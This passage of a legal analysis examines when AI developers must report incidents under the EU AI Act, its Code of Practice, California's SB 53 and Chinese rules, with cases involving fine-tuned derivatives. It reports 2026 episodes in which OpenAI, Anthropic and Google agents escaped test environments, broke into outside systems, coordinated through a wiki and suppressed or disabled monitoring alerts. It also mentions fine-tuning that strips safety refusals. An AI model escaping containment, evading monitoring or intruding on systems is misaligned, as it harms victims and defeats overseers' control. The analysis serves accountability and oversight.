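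The lawsuits rely on older law about preventing harm. In California, *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) requires a psychotherapist to take reasonable steps to protect a potential victim once the therapist has determined, or under professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. A court might not extend that duty to a chatbot company, which has no professional relationship with its users and has far more users than a therapist has patients. But the *Tarasoff* duty starts with knowledge of the danger, so it can apply while there is still time to warn someone.

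A reporting law could use a similar trigger, but the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that there would be disputes over whose assessment counts. Medicine Hat News reports that the family's claim alleges employees saw an "imminent risk of serious harm to others", while the leadership allegedly saw no imminent threat. If any employee's knowledge started the deadline, as it does for ordinary medical-device reports in the United States, it would have started when those employees saw the risk, but it would never have started if only a decision by the leadership counted.

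### Contracts that require customers to speak up

A developer can use its contracts to fill part of the gap in the hospital example. According to the Code's recitals, cooperation with downstream firms may involve agreements to share information about systemic risks. The AI Act, however, mostly provides for information to pass from the developer to downstream firms. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement under which the supplier of a component gives the provider of a high-risk system the information and help the provider needs to comply. The software firm could use that agreement to obtain the developer's logs, but the article doesn't require the firm to report incidents to the developer.

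A useful notice clause would start the deadline when the API customer suspects an incident, since waiting for proof may take weeks. In the hospital example, if the contract had required the software firm to notify the developer within 24 hours of hearing of the incident, the developer would have known by 9 March instead of 10 March. That clause would not have shortened the first two days, when only the hospital, as the deployer, knew. To shorten that delay, the developer would have to require the firm to put a similar clause in its contracts with hospitals.

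An earlier notice also starts the developer's deadline earlier, so a developer that thinks only about deadlines has some reason not to ask for one. The better reason to include the clause is that the developer may be able to fix the fault before the same agent damages a second hospital. A contractual duty to notify normally wouldn't by itself make the customer's awareness count as the developer's, because the customer doesn't run its product on the developer's behalf.

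Customers have their own reasons not to notify the developer, since a notice might give it grounds to suspend their access and could become evidence in a lawsuit. The developer could promise not to treat a notice as an admission or a breach of contract, and to send the customer the relevant logs within a day. A small software firm that can't explain what its agent did would probably value the logs more than the legal assurances.

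Sometimes there are no logs to send. In 2025, OpenAI kept API data for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse, but it didn't store prompts and outputs for customers it had approved for "zero data retention". Even under the default rule, the developer would have had no prompts to examine if the hospital had discovered the damage in an audit six weeks later.

A developer without the content may still know that the software firm's account was active at 02:00 on 6 March, but not what the agent did. It would be odd if this missing information let the developer say that it was never aware of its model's involvement. The more sensible reading is that the developer becomes aware when it receives a detailed report from the customer with the model's output attached, because its own servers won't provide better evidence. A bare accusation wouldn't be enough, but it should lead the developer to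 ask for the customer's records straight away.

Those records may well exist. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. But the logs might record only that the agent changed a file, without the prompt that led to the change. A developer that agrees to store nothing can ask the customer to keep the full prompts and outputs for the same six months and to hand over the relevant ones after an incident. The hospital's data would stay with the hospital and its supplier until something went wrong, and the developer could still complete the root-cause analysis that the Code requires in the final report.

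## Who must report when the model has been fine-tuned by someone else?

Suppose a firm that sells swimming-pool chemicals fine-tunes a developer's model on its product manuals so that the model can answer customers' questions. One manual contains a misprint. The fine-tuned model tells a customer to mix two products that together give off chlorine gas, and the customer dies.

A fine-tuned model, or derivative, makes it harder to learn of an incident and to establish its cause. The developer may never hear about the death, because the firm that fine-tuned the model may run the derivative on its own computers and under its own brand. If the developer does hear, it can argue that its original model would have warned the customer and that the misprint is to blame. The firm knows what it changed, but frontier AI laws mostly regulate the companies that trained the original models.

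### The one-third rule

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Recital 97 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that people may fine-tune models "into new models". The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the new one.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission assumes a change is that significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

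If the developer trained its model with 3×10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26. A fine-tuning run of 10^23 operations, which would be very large for a set of pool manuals, is a thousandth of the threshold.

Developers often keep secret how much compute they used for training. A modifier that can't be expected to know this figure, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

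| Original model | Does the modifier know the original figure? | Line | A fine-tune of 10^23 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^26, systemic risk | Yes | 10^26 | 0.1% of the line |
| 3×10^26, systemic risk | No, and can't estimate it | 3.3×10^24 | 3% of the line |
| 10^24, no systemic risk | Yes | 3.3×10^23 | 30% of the line |
| 10^24, no systemic risk | No, and can't estimate it | 3.3×10^22 | 3 times the line |

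A modifier can therefore become a provider because it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it spent 10^25 operations modifying the largest model in the table, it would be a provider only if it lacked that figure. It may be able to estimate the figure, since training compute usually grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, but the number of examples may be secret too.

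A modifier whose changes to a systemic-risk model exceed the threshold takes on the obligations for such models, including incident reporting. The Act's recitals limit a modifier's obligations to its own modification, but the Commission spells out that limit only for documentation and copyright. So a modifier above the threshold probably couldn't refuse to report an incident on the grounds that the fault was already in the original model.

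Very few modifiers will be in that position. The European Commission's *General FAQ* expects them to become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, considers measuring the change directly. Its framework compares the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, and treats compute and data as possible proxies.

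The one-third rule is only indicative, and the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge describes "significant change" as a case-by-case question. So the Commission could treat a modification that cost 20 cents as significant if it removed a model's refusals to help with weapons, but the modifier would have had little warning.

### Does the original provider's duty cover the derivative?

The pool firm is far below the threshold, so under Article 55 either the developer has to report the death or nobody does. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers from the guidelines that the original provider stays responsible for small modifications, even when someone else makes them. The Commission's reason for the threshold supports this. It believes the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk, which implies that the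 provider can reasonably foresee the effect of a smaller one.

The guidelines also contain an argument for the opposite view. They treat any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, but "different considerations apply" if another actor modifies the model. On a literal reading, the pool firm's derivative could no longer count as part of the developer's model and still have no provider of its own.

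For signatories of the Code of Practice, the answer depends on what "model" means. According to the glossary by Samwald and colleagues, a model can have many versions, such as "versions fine-tuned for different purposes", and "model" means the relevant versions "as the context requires". The glossary doesn't specify who must have done the fine-tuning, so a developer could argue that only its own versions count.

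I think the context favours reading the duty to report incidents as covering versions of a model that others have modified. Signatories to the Code must make it easier for downstream modifiers to report incidents to them, which would have little point if incidents with modified models didn't count. Signatories' safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks. The Code's examples of monitoring include collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow. Its glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by other actors.

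On this reading, the Code's ten-day limit applies to the customer's death. The developer could still object that the misprint, not its model, led to the death. That objection has some force if the original model gives the correct warning in every test, because the original then contributed only the ability to write a convincing answer. It has much less force when a modifier has only removed the refusals, because the dangerous knowledge then came from the original training.

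Even if the derivative counts as a separate model, the developer must still take the death into account. The Code lists a serious incident with a "similar model" as an example of a reason for the developer to update its own risk report to the AI Office. That update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", not a fixed number of days.

Orrick mentions an exception, which it traces to the Commission's general guide to product rules. If the licensee markets the modified model under its own name or trademark, the original provider may no longer be responsible. The pool firm would then owe systemic-risk duties for its chlorine chatbot. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change. It would also mean that the one-third rule rarely matters, because so many firms rename the models they fine-tune.

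The AI Office has since published answers to further questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, they link responsibility to how much the model was modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. This suggests that who runs a modified model may matter, as well as how much computing went into it.

### "Its frontier models" in California

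Under SB 53, the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A fine-tuned version of a model trained with 3×10^26 operations therefore appears to be a frontier model, however little fine-tuning the customer does.

The customer is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the customer has used only 10^23 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count for a frontier model as cumulative, so the state could argue that the original run counts towards the customer's total. But that reading would give anyone who fine-tuned a large open model at home 15 days to report a critical safety incident, even though the Legislature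 wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

That leaves the original developer, which must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". "Pertaining to" is broad, but "its" might exclude a version that a customer made and controls. The statute's definition of "deploy" is evidence against that reading, because it includes making a model available to a third party for "modification" or "copying", and a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's deployment. If a customer's version helps someone build a weapon that kills 60 people, the original developer may have materially contributed to the deaths by deploying the model, in which case the incident would be reportable.

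The argument is weaker for the other kinds of critical safety incident, which don't mention deployment. Suppose a customer fine-tunes an agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent escapes the customer's control and injures someone. This looks like a "loss of control of a frontier model", but the developer could say the model was no longer its own. If the licence had forbidden the change, the developer would find it harder to avoid reporting, because unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is reportable when it results in injury.

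Deception is the narrowest category, because the model must deceive its frontier developer. A derivative that deceives the customer running it doesn't qualify.

### Services built on a registered model in China

China's network-operator rules apply regardless of what caused the harm, so the pool firm would have to report an incident on its own network no matter who trained or fine-tuned the model.

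The Cyberspace Administration of China has two procedures for public chatbots, described in its January 2025 announcement of registered services. A generative AI service normally needs a full filing, but an application that directly calls a model that has already been filed needs only a simpler registration with the local office. The word "directly" suggests that a firm that fine-tunes the model first would need its own filing, though the announcement doesn't discuss fine-tuning.

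Under either procedure, the firm offering the chatbot must report unlawful content as a provider. A developer that publishes weights but offers no service probably isn't a provider. Services must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 has a similar rule, though one would help an injured customer or a regulator find the original developer.

### On the platform, under licence, or in the open

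How much the developer can find out depends on where the fine-tuned model runs. The table assumes that the original model is above both the EU and Californian thresholds and that the modification is small.

| | Developer's own platform | Licensed copy run by the customer | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the derivative's answers | Developer and customer | Customer | Whoever runs it |
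| Who can test whether the fine-tuning caused the error | Developer | Customer | Anyone with both sets of weights |
| Who must report a death in the EU | Developer | Probably the developer, if it finds out | Probably the developer, if it finds out |
| Who must report an injury from loss of control in California | Probably the developer | Perhaps the developer | Perhaps the developer |

When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's platform, the developer keeps the weights and runs the fine-tuning. The Commission considers control over the weights a potentially important factor in deciding who modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. The developer may therefore count as having modified the model, which would make the fine-tuned version part of the original model's lifecycle.

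The developer is also best placed to find the cause. If the original model gives the deadly advice in 1 of 1,000 runs and the derivative gives it in 300 of 1,000, the fine-tuning is very likely responsible, and the developer can look for the misprint in the training file if it has kept the file. But someone still has to tell the developer that a customer died.

**With a licensed copy**, the pool firm holds nearly all the evidence: the logs, the manuals and both sets of weights. The Commission treats copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as placing it on the market, so the developer is the provider of a model it can't observe. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires a small modifier to tell the developer about the death. The licence can require this, and should also require the customer to keep the training data and an unmodified copy of the model, because otherwise nobody may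 be able to repeat the comparison later.

When a model's weights are open, its developer usually has no logs and may not know who has modified it. One person may fine-tune the model, a second may merge it with another model, and a third may sell the result under a new name. The developer could read about the customer's death, and even learn the chatbot's name, without realising that its own model was involved, in which case its deadline under the Code wouldn't have started.

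Releasing a model openly doesn't remove the duty to report. The Commission exempts some open models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider, so the duty doesn't pass to the website that hosts the weights. The Code suggests monitoring software repositories, public forums and social media, which might reveal a popular derivative but probably not one built into a pool firm's help page.

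Post-market monitoring, as the Code defines it, also ends when the developer retires the model from the market, though people can keep using their copies for years afterwards. The duty to report covers the model's entire lifecycle, which in the Commission's view includes its use. The developer may therefore still have to report incidents after its main way of discovering them has ended.

A developer can avoid being the provider in the EU by clearly excluding distribution and use of its model there. If a firm then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission regards that firm as the model's provider, even if it hasn't crossed the one-third threshold. A small company that overlooks the exclusion in the licence could therefore acquire a frontier developer's reporting duties.

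### Incidents that nobody has to report

The thresholds leave a gap when two companies exceed the EU's compute threshold for presuming systemic risk only together. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 operations, just below that threshold, and another company adds 2×10^24. The total, 1.1×10^25, is above it. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't normally a provider, and the first company's own model never crossed the threshold. Unless the Commission intervenes, for example by designating the model, neither company has to report under Article 55.

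The same thing can happen in California with figures ten times larger. If one company uses 9×10^25 operations and another adds 2×10^25, the result may be a frontier model without a frontier developer, because neither company has used 10^26 operations. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with smaller foundation models. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, an amendment to the bill excluded models below the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology could recommend a change in its first review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027.

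A similar problem arises in the EU when several unrelated companies modify a model one after another. The guidelines don't explain whether to add their changes together. If five companies each use a tenth of the original compute, together they use half the original amount, but none of them crosses the threshold alone.

The more common problem is probably that the developer doesn't know its model was involved. In the EU, the pool shop has no duty to report as a modifier, and the developer's deadline doesn't start until it learns of its model's involvement. Article 73 probably won't help once it takes effect, because a shop's chatbot is unlikely to be a high-risk system. In California, a single death from bad advice isn't a critical safety incident, so nobody would have to report it even if everyone knew the model was involved. Requiring companies that sell modified models to name the original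 model and pass reports of serious harm to its developer would close much of the EU gap, without making a pool shop assess systemic risk.

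## When did developers know about the 2026 intrusions by their own agents?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each learned that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during training or testing. A developer that runs its own agents keeps its own logs, so it doesn't have to wait for a customer to report a problem. But it may still learn what happened in stages. One team may notice odd behaviour and another may handle an alert weeks later, while the victim holds the rest of the evidence.

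| Episode | Agents entered | Developer learned | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier signs | Public announcement, 21 July |
| OpenAI agent and an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Notice to the Australian government, 10 September |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public announcement, 30 July |
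| Google's Gemini, in a contractor's test | May | No public date | Confirmation in September |

The deadlines calculated below illustrate timing and are not findings that anyone owed a report. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days from awareness of the model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery of a critical safety incident. The calculations assume that each intrusion met both definitions. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and California has rejected the SB 53 one for Hugging Face.

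### Hugging Face, from the first signs to the announcement

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, when agents left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
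- On 27 June a monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They take it offline, and cyber tests resume on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July agents break into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July Hugging Face discloses the attack.
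- On 17 July OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July a new alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents in its own research systems. It sees no connection with Hugging Face yet.
- On 20 July OpenAI compares its evidence with Hugging Face's, finds that they match, and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role the next day. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So for four days the public knew about the harm, but nobody outside OpenAI could easily have identified the model.

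The date of the intrusion depends on which actions one counts. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but the activity inside its own systems lasted only about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Which of those dates would start a deadline?

The table shows when each deadline would end if it started on each of the possible dates.

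| Start | What had happened | Code, 5 days | SB 53, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team had seen unauthorised internet access | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Staff had linked an alert to the test | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Staff had found the compromised server | 10 July | 20 July |
| 11 July | Agents had entered Hugging Face | 16 July | 26 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | 21 July | 31 July |
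| 19 July | OpenAI was investigating a new alert | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI had evidence of its models' role | 25 July | 4 August |

If only actual knowledge counts, 20 July is the best candidate for the date OpenAI knew, because nobody there appears to have linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion before then. The European Data Protection Board's approach to data breaches, which allows a short investigation before a company counts as aware, would probably lead to the same date, because OpenAI made that link only about a day after the alert.

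The argument for 16 July relies on what OpenAI already knew. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over a server in early July, and now another company was reporting an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Someone who knew all three facts might have checked the logs that afternoon. But different teams knew different parts, and many other companies, as well as criminals, run AI agents. OpenAI's call to Hugging Face on 17 July suggests that it saw itself as a possible victim.

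Counting from 11 July requires constructive knowledge, since OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI gives this date some support by estimating that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The admission is stronger support than the estimate, because a company can be careless if it lacked monitoring its experts had already recommended, but not merely because it lacked a tool it built later.

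But with better monitoring, OpenAI might have stopped the test on 10 July, and there would have been no intrusion to report. A due-care rule that starts the deadline on 11 July therefore assumes that OpenAI would have noticed its agents' activity in time to report the intrusion but too late to prevent it.

The three earlier dates can't sensibly start a deadline for the Hugging Face intrusion, because a company can't be aware of an incident that hasn't happened, even if it has had warnings. If the Code's five-day deadline had started on 27 June, it would have ended nine days before agents entered Hugging Face.

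On 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of one of its own servers, and that knowledge could start a deadline for a separate incident, the takeover itself. If the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's deadline ended on 10 July, and the AI Office would have learned that agents had broken out of a test the day before they entered Hugging Face. The takeover probably wasn't serious enough, because the server belonged to a research environment and the activity didn't affect customers. But the example shows why it is useful to report incidents that stay inside the developer's network, since a regulator could at least have asked why the tests had resumed.

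### Who at OpenAI knew about the warnings?

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand in early July that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. A team had seen messages between agents in May, and the staff who handled the 27 June alert had worked out that agents were using a server as a message board.

The company knew about the messages in May if any employee's knowledge counted, as it does for ordinary medical-device reports in the United States, but learned of them weeks later if only the response leaders' knowledge counted. The rule on whose knowledge counts would make little difference for the Hugging Face intrusion, because no employee seems to have known about it before 20 July. It would make a large difference for the takeover of the server or the unauthorised internet access, which staff had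 seen for themselves.

The evidence on these points comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore starts after the three early warnings and stops before Hugging Face's disclosure. It can show what the agents did but can't confirm when OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI concedes in its own report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

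OpenAI kept learning about the incident after 20 July. In an update on 28 July, it disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other tests. If each of these were a separate serious incident, each would have its own date of awareness. Five days from the update would be 2 August, the day the Commission's enforcement powers began. It seems more sensible to treat the four accounts as part of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI could then have added them to an earlier report.

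### Anthropic finds three intrusions in old test runs

Anthropic learned about its intrusions when it reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently because of the Hugging Face incident, and found three in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' production systems, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports. It announced the findings on 30 July. The tests dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

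The first intrusion happened at least three months before the public heard of it. Anthropic had records of the runs the whole time, but if only actual knowledge counts, the deadlines would start on the day a reviewer recognised an intrusion. If the review began after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, that day fell between 21 and 30 July. The Code's five days would then have ended between 26 July and 4 August, and SB 53's 15 days between 5 and 14 August.

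A regulator who wanted an earlier date would have to argue that a careful developer would have read the records sooner. For the period before July, that argument looks fairly weak with 140,000 runs to read, unless something had drawn attention to a particular run, such as a complaint from one of the three organisations or an alert from the test software. After 21 July, any developer that tests its agents' hacking skills would struggle to justify leaving such records unread.

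The three intrusions might also have been discovered on three different dates. If a reviewer found one on 22 July and another on 29 July, the Code's five-day deadline would require the developer to report the first by 27 July, before the review had ended. A developer conducting a large review would do better to report the first intrusion it confirms and add the others later.

### The Medicare portal and the Gemini test

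An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California's complaint against OpenAI mentions non-public data that OpenAI models accessed on Australian government websites in June. The complaint is probably referring at least partly to the same episode.

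The deadlines can only be given as ranges without the exact day in August when OpenAI learned of the intrusion. The Code's five days would have ended between 6 August and 5 September, and SB 53's 15 days between 16 August and 15 September. OpenAI notified Australia after 5 September, so more than five days after it learned of the intrusion. The notice came within 15 days only if OpenAI learned of the intrusion on 26 August or later.

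Those comparisons measure speed rather than compliance, because Australia's government isn't the authority that receives reports under either law, and the Code's stated aim is to protect people in the EU. Notifying the victim serves another purpose, because the operator of a health portal can then close an account or check its records. Neither the Code's reporting deadline nor SB 53's requires a developer to notify the organisation whose systems its agent entered.

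Google's Gemini model entered an outside system in May during a test run by a contractor, the security company Irregular. Public confirmation came in September, but Google may have learned of the episode much earlier, since a company can know about an incident for months before confirming it publicly.

If Irregular recognised the intrusion by 31 May and its knowledge counted as Google's, the Code's deadline would have fallen by 5 June and SB 53's by 15 June. If only Google's own knowledge counted, both deadlines would run from when Irregular told Google or Google found out some other way. The data-breach rules support the later date, but the argument for the earlier one is stronger here than for an independent evaluator, because Irregular was doing work that Google would otherwise do itself.

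### What the European Commission heard, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the European Commission before they told the public, Commission officials said on 31 July (quoted in The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI must therefore have informed the Commission by 21 July. That met the Code's five-day deadline if the five days started on 16 July or later, but was probably too late if they started on 11 July.

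Informing the Commission isn't necessarily the same as filing an initial report under the Code. The officials added that both companies would send more information, so the first contact may have been short.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received a formal incident report from OpenAI about a different episode. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived, so the public cannot tell how quickly OpenAI filed it.

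The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found the agents before OpenAI or the AI Office did. The wiki's pages were public and the agents stated their origin, so anyone who looked could have seen a sign of OpenAI's involvement from May onwards. If OpenAI learned of the edits from the researchers, a deadline based on actual knowledge would have started only after the agents had stopped. OpenAI might have found the edits earlier by reviewing outside sources, as the Code requires, but few people would think to check a small German wiki.

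No report to the AI Office about the Medicare or Gemini episode is publicly known.

By 1 September the Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers, and by mid-October it was investigating the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked for details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The Commission hasn't found a breach of the AI Act.

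The EU AI Act may not cover the intrusions, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some experts think this exempts the intrusions altogether. A Commission official disagrees and argues that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The Next Web raises a related objection that Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, but OpenAI never released the research model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

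That objection is weaker than it looks in the Hugging Face case because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part. Under the Code, a model need only have been involved, directly or indirectly, so a smaller role may be enough. The objection would be much stronger if the research model had acted alone. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

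### Why California saw no reportable incident

According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California took the position that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. On that view, OpenAI's 15-day reporting period never started. The dates in the table would matter only if the intrusion had also, for example, injured a patient at a hospital that depended on the affected systems.

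The wording of SB 53 supports the state's position. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The cost of the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. SB 53 covers internal models, so OpenAI could not have argued that the research model was exempt because it was never released. That defence might work in the EU, although a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable there even if nobody is injured.

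Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm, and it could cover a similar case. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the clause applies only if the model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as California's attorney general notes in his suit (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). That behaviour is closer to what the clause describes than the Hugging Face intrusion is, but whether it increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement.

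Governor Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 before signing Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. Wiener told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also argue that the Hugging Face incident shows a need for better information-sharing requirements.

### The attorney general's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment before the Hugging Face attack, while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

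When a reporting deadline started would depend on whether the company ignored a sign or missed it. If someone at the company saw a sign and ignored it, the company may have actual knowledge of what it revealed, but a missed sign can count only under a rule of constructive knowledge. OpenAI's own chronology contains examples of both. The staff who examined the 27 June alert understood that agents were behaving in unintended ways but still advised against stopping the test. The leaders who didn't see the importance of the agents' messages in July missed something that others in the company already knew.

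Bonta doesn't need to settle that question to win. His two claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

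The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when Bonta sued. Not all of these were successful attacks, and probably few if any would meet SB 53's threshold. But the gap suggests that OpenAI knew of more than 50 incidents it had not publicly reported. Bonta's office also says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, so the full number may be higher (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

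One incident in the complaint shows how automated detection can come before human knowledge. On 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the state, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. Two hours make little difference to a 15-day deadline, but they would be half of the four hours that most Chinese network operators have to report.

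OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the state seemed to be blaming the company alone for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. But his reply doesn't address the narrower allegation about the warnings of May, June and July, which depends on what OpenAI's own staff saw.

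No court has ruled on any of this, but the case could produce the first independent evidence of who at OpenAI knew what and when, because the state can demand alerts, messages and testimony. Bonta's office had already served an investigative subpoena in September (October, according to IBTimes UK).

### Proposals for earlier knowledge and shorter deadlines

In August, before the suit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

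A monitoring duty would make the date of discovery earlier. But a developer could detect an event like the Hugging Face intrusion within minutes and still owe California no report if nobody was hurt. To make such an event reportable, the Legislature would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI may have a commercial interest in the proposal. Its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and one expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could hold back competitors. Smaller developers may find monitoring expensive, but that is a reason to match the duty to a model's abilities, not to let a capable model run unmonitored.

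OpenAI's internal changes would also make it easier to determine when it knew of an incident. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning behaviour. Those staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company that followed this procedure would have a record of an employee's knowledge within about an hour of most serious alerts, and would struggle to argue that it became aware days later.

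OpenAI also introduced a disclosure framework in September and has been publishing some incidents voluntarily. A company can change a voluntary framework or interpret it loosely, and a public promise doesn't start a statutory deadline. The disclosure framework could become legally binding if OpenAI included it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, FRONTIER, a federal bill from July 2026, would allow 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal, and three of its four kinds of incident would require no harm. If the 72 hours had started on 20 July, the deadline for reporting the Hugging Face intrusion would have been 23 July. In November, Newsom recommended expanding California's incident reporting, which could bring similar intrusions under SB 53 if the Legislature lowers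 the threshold of harm.
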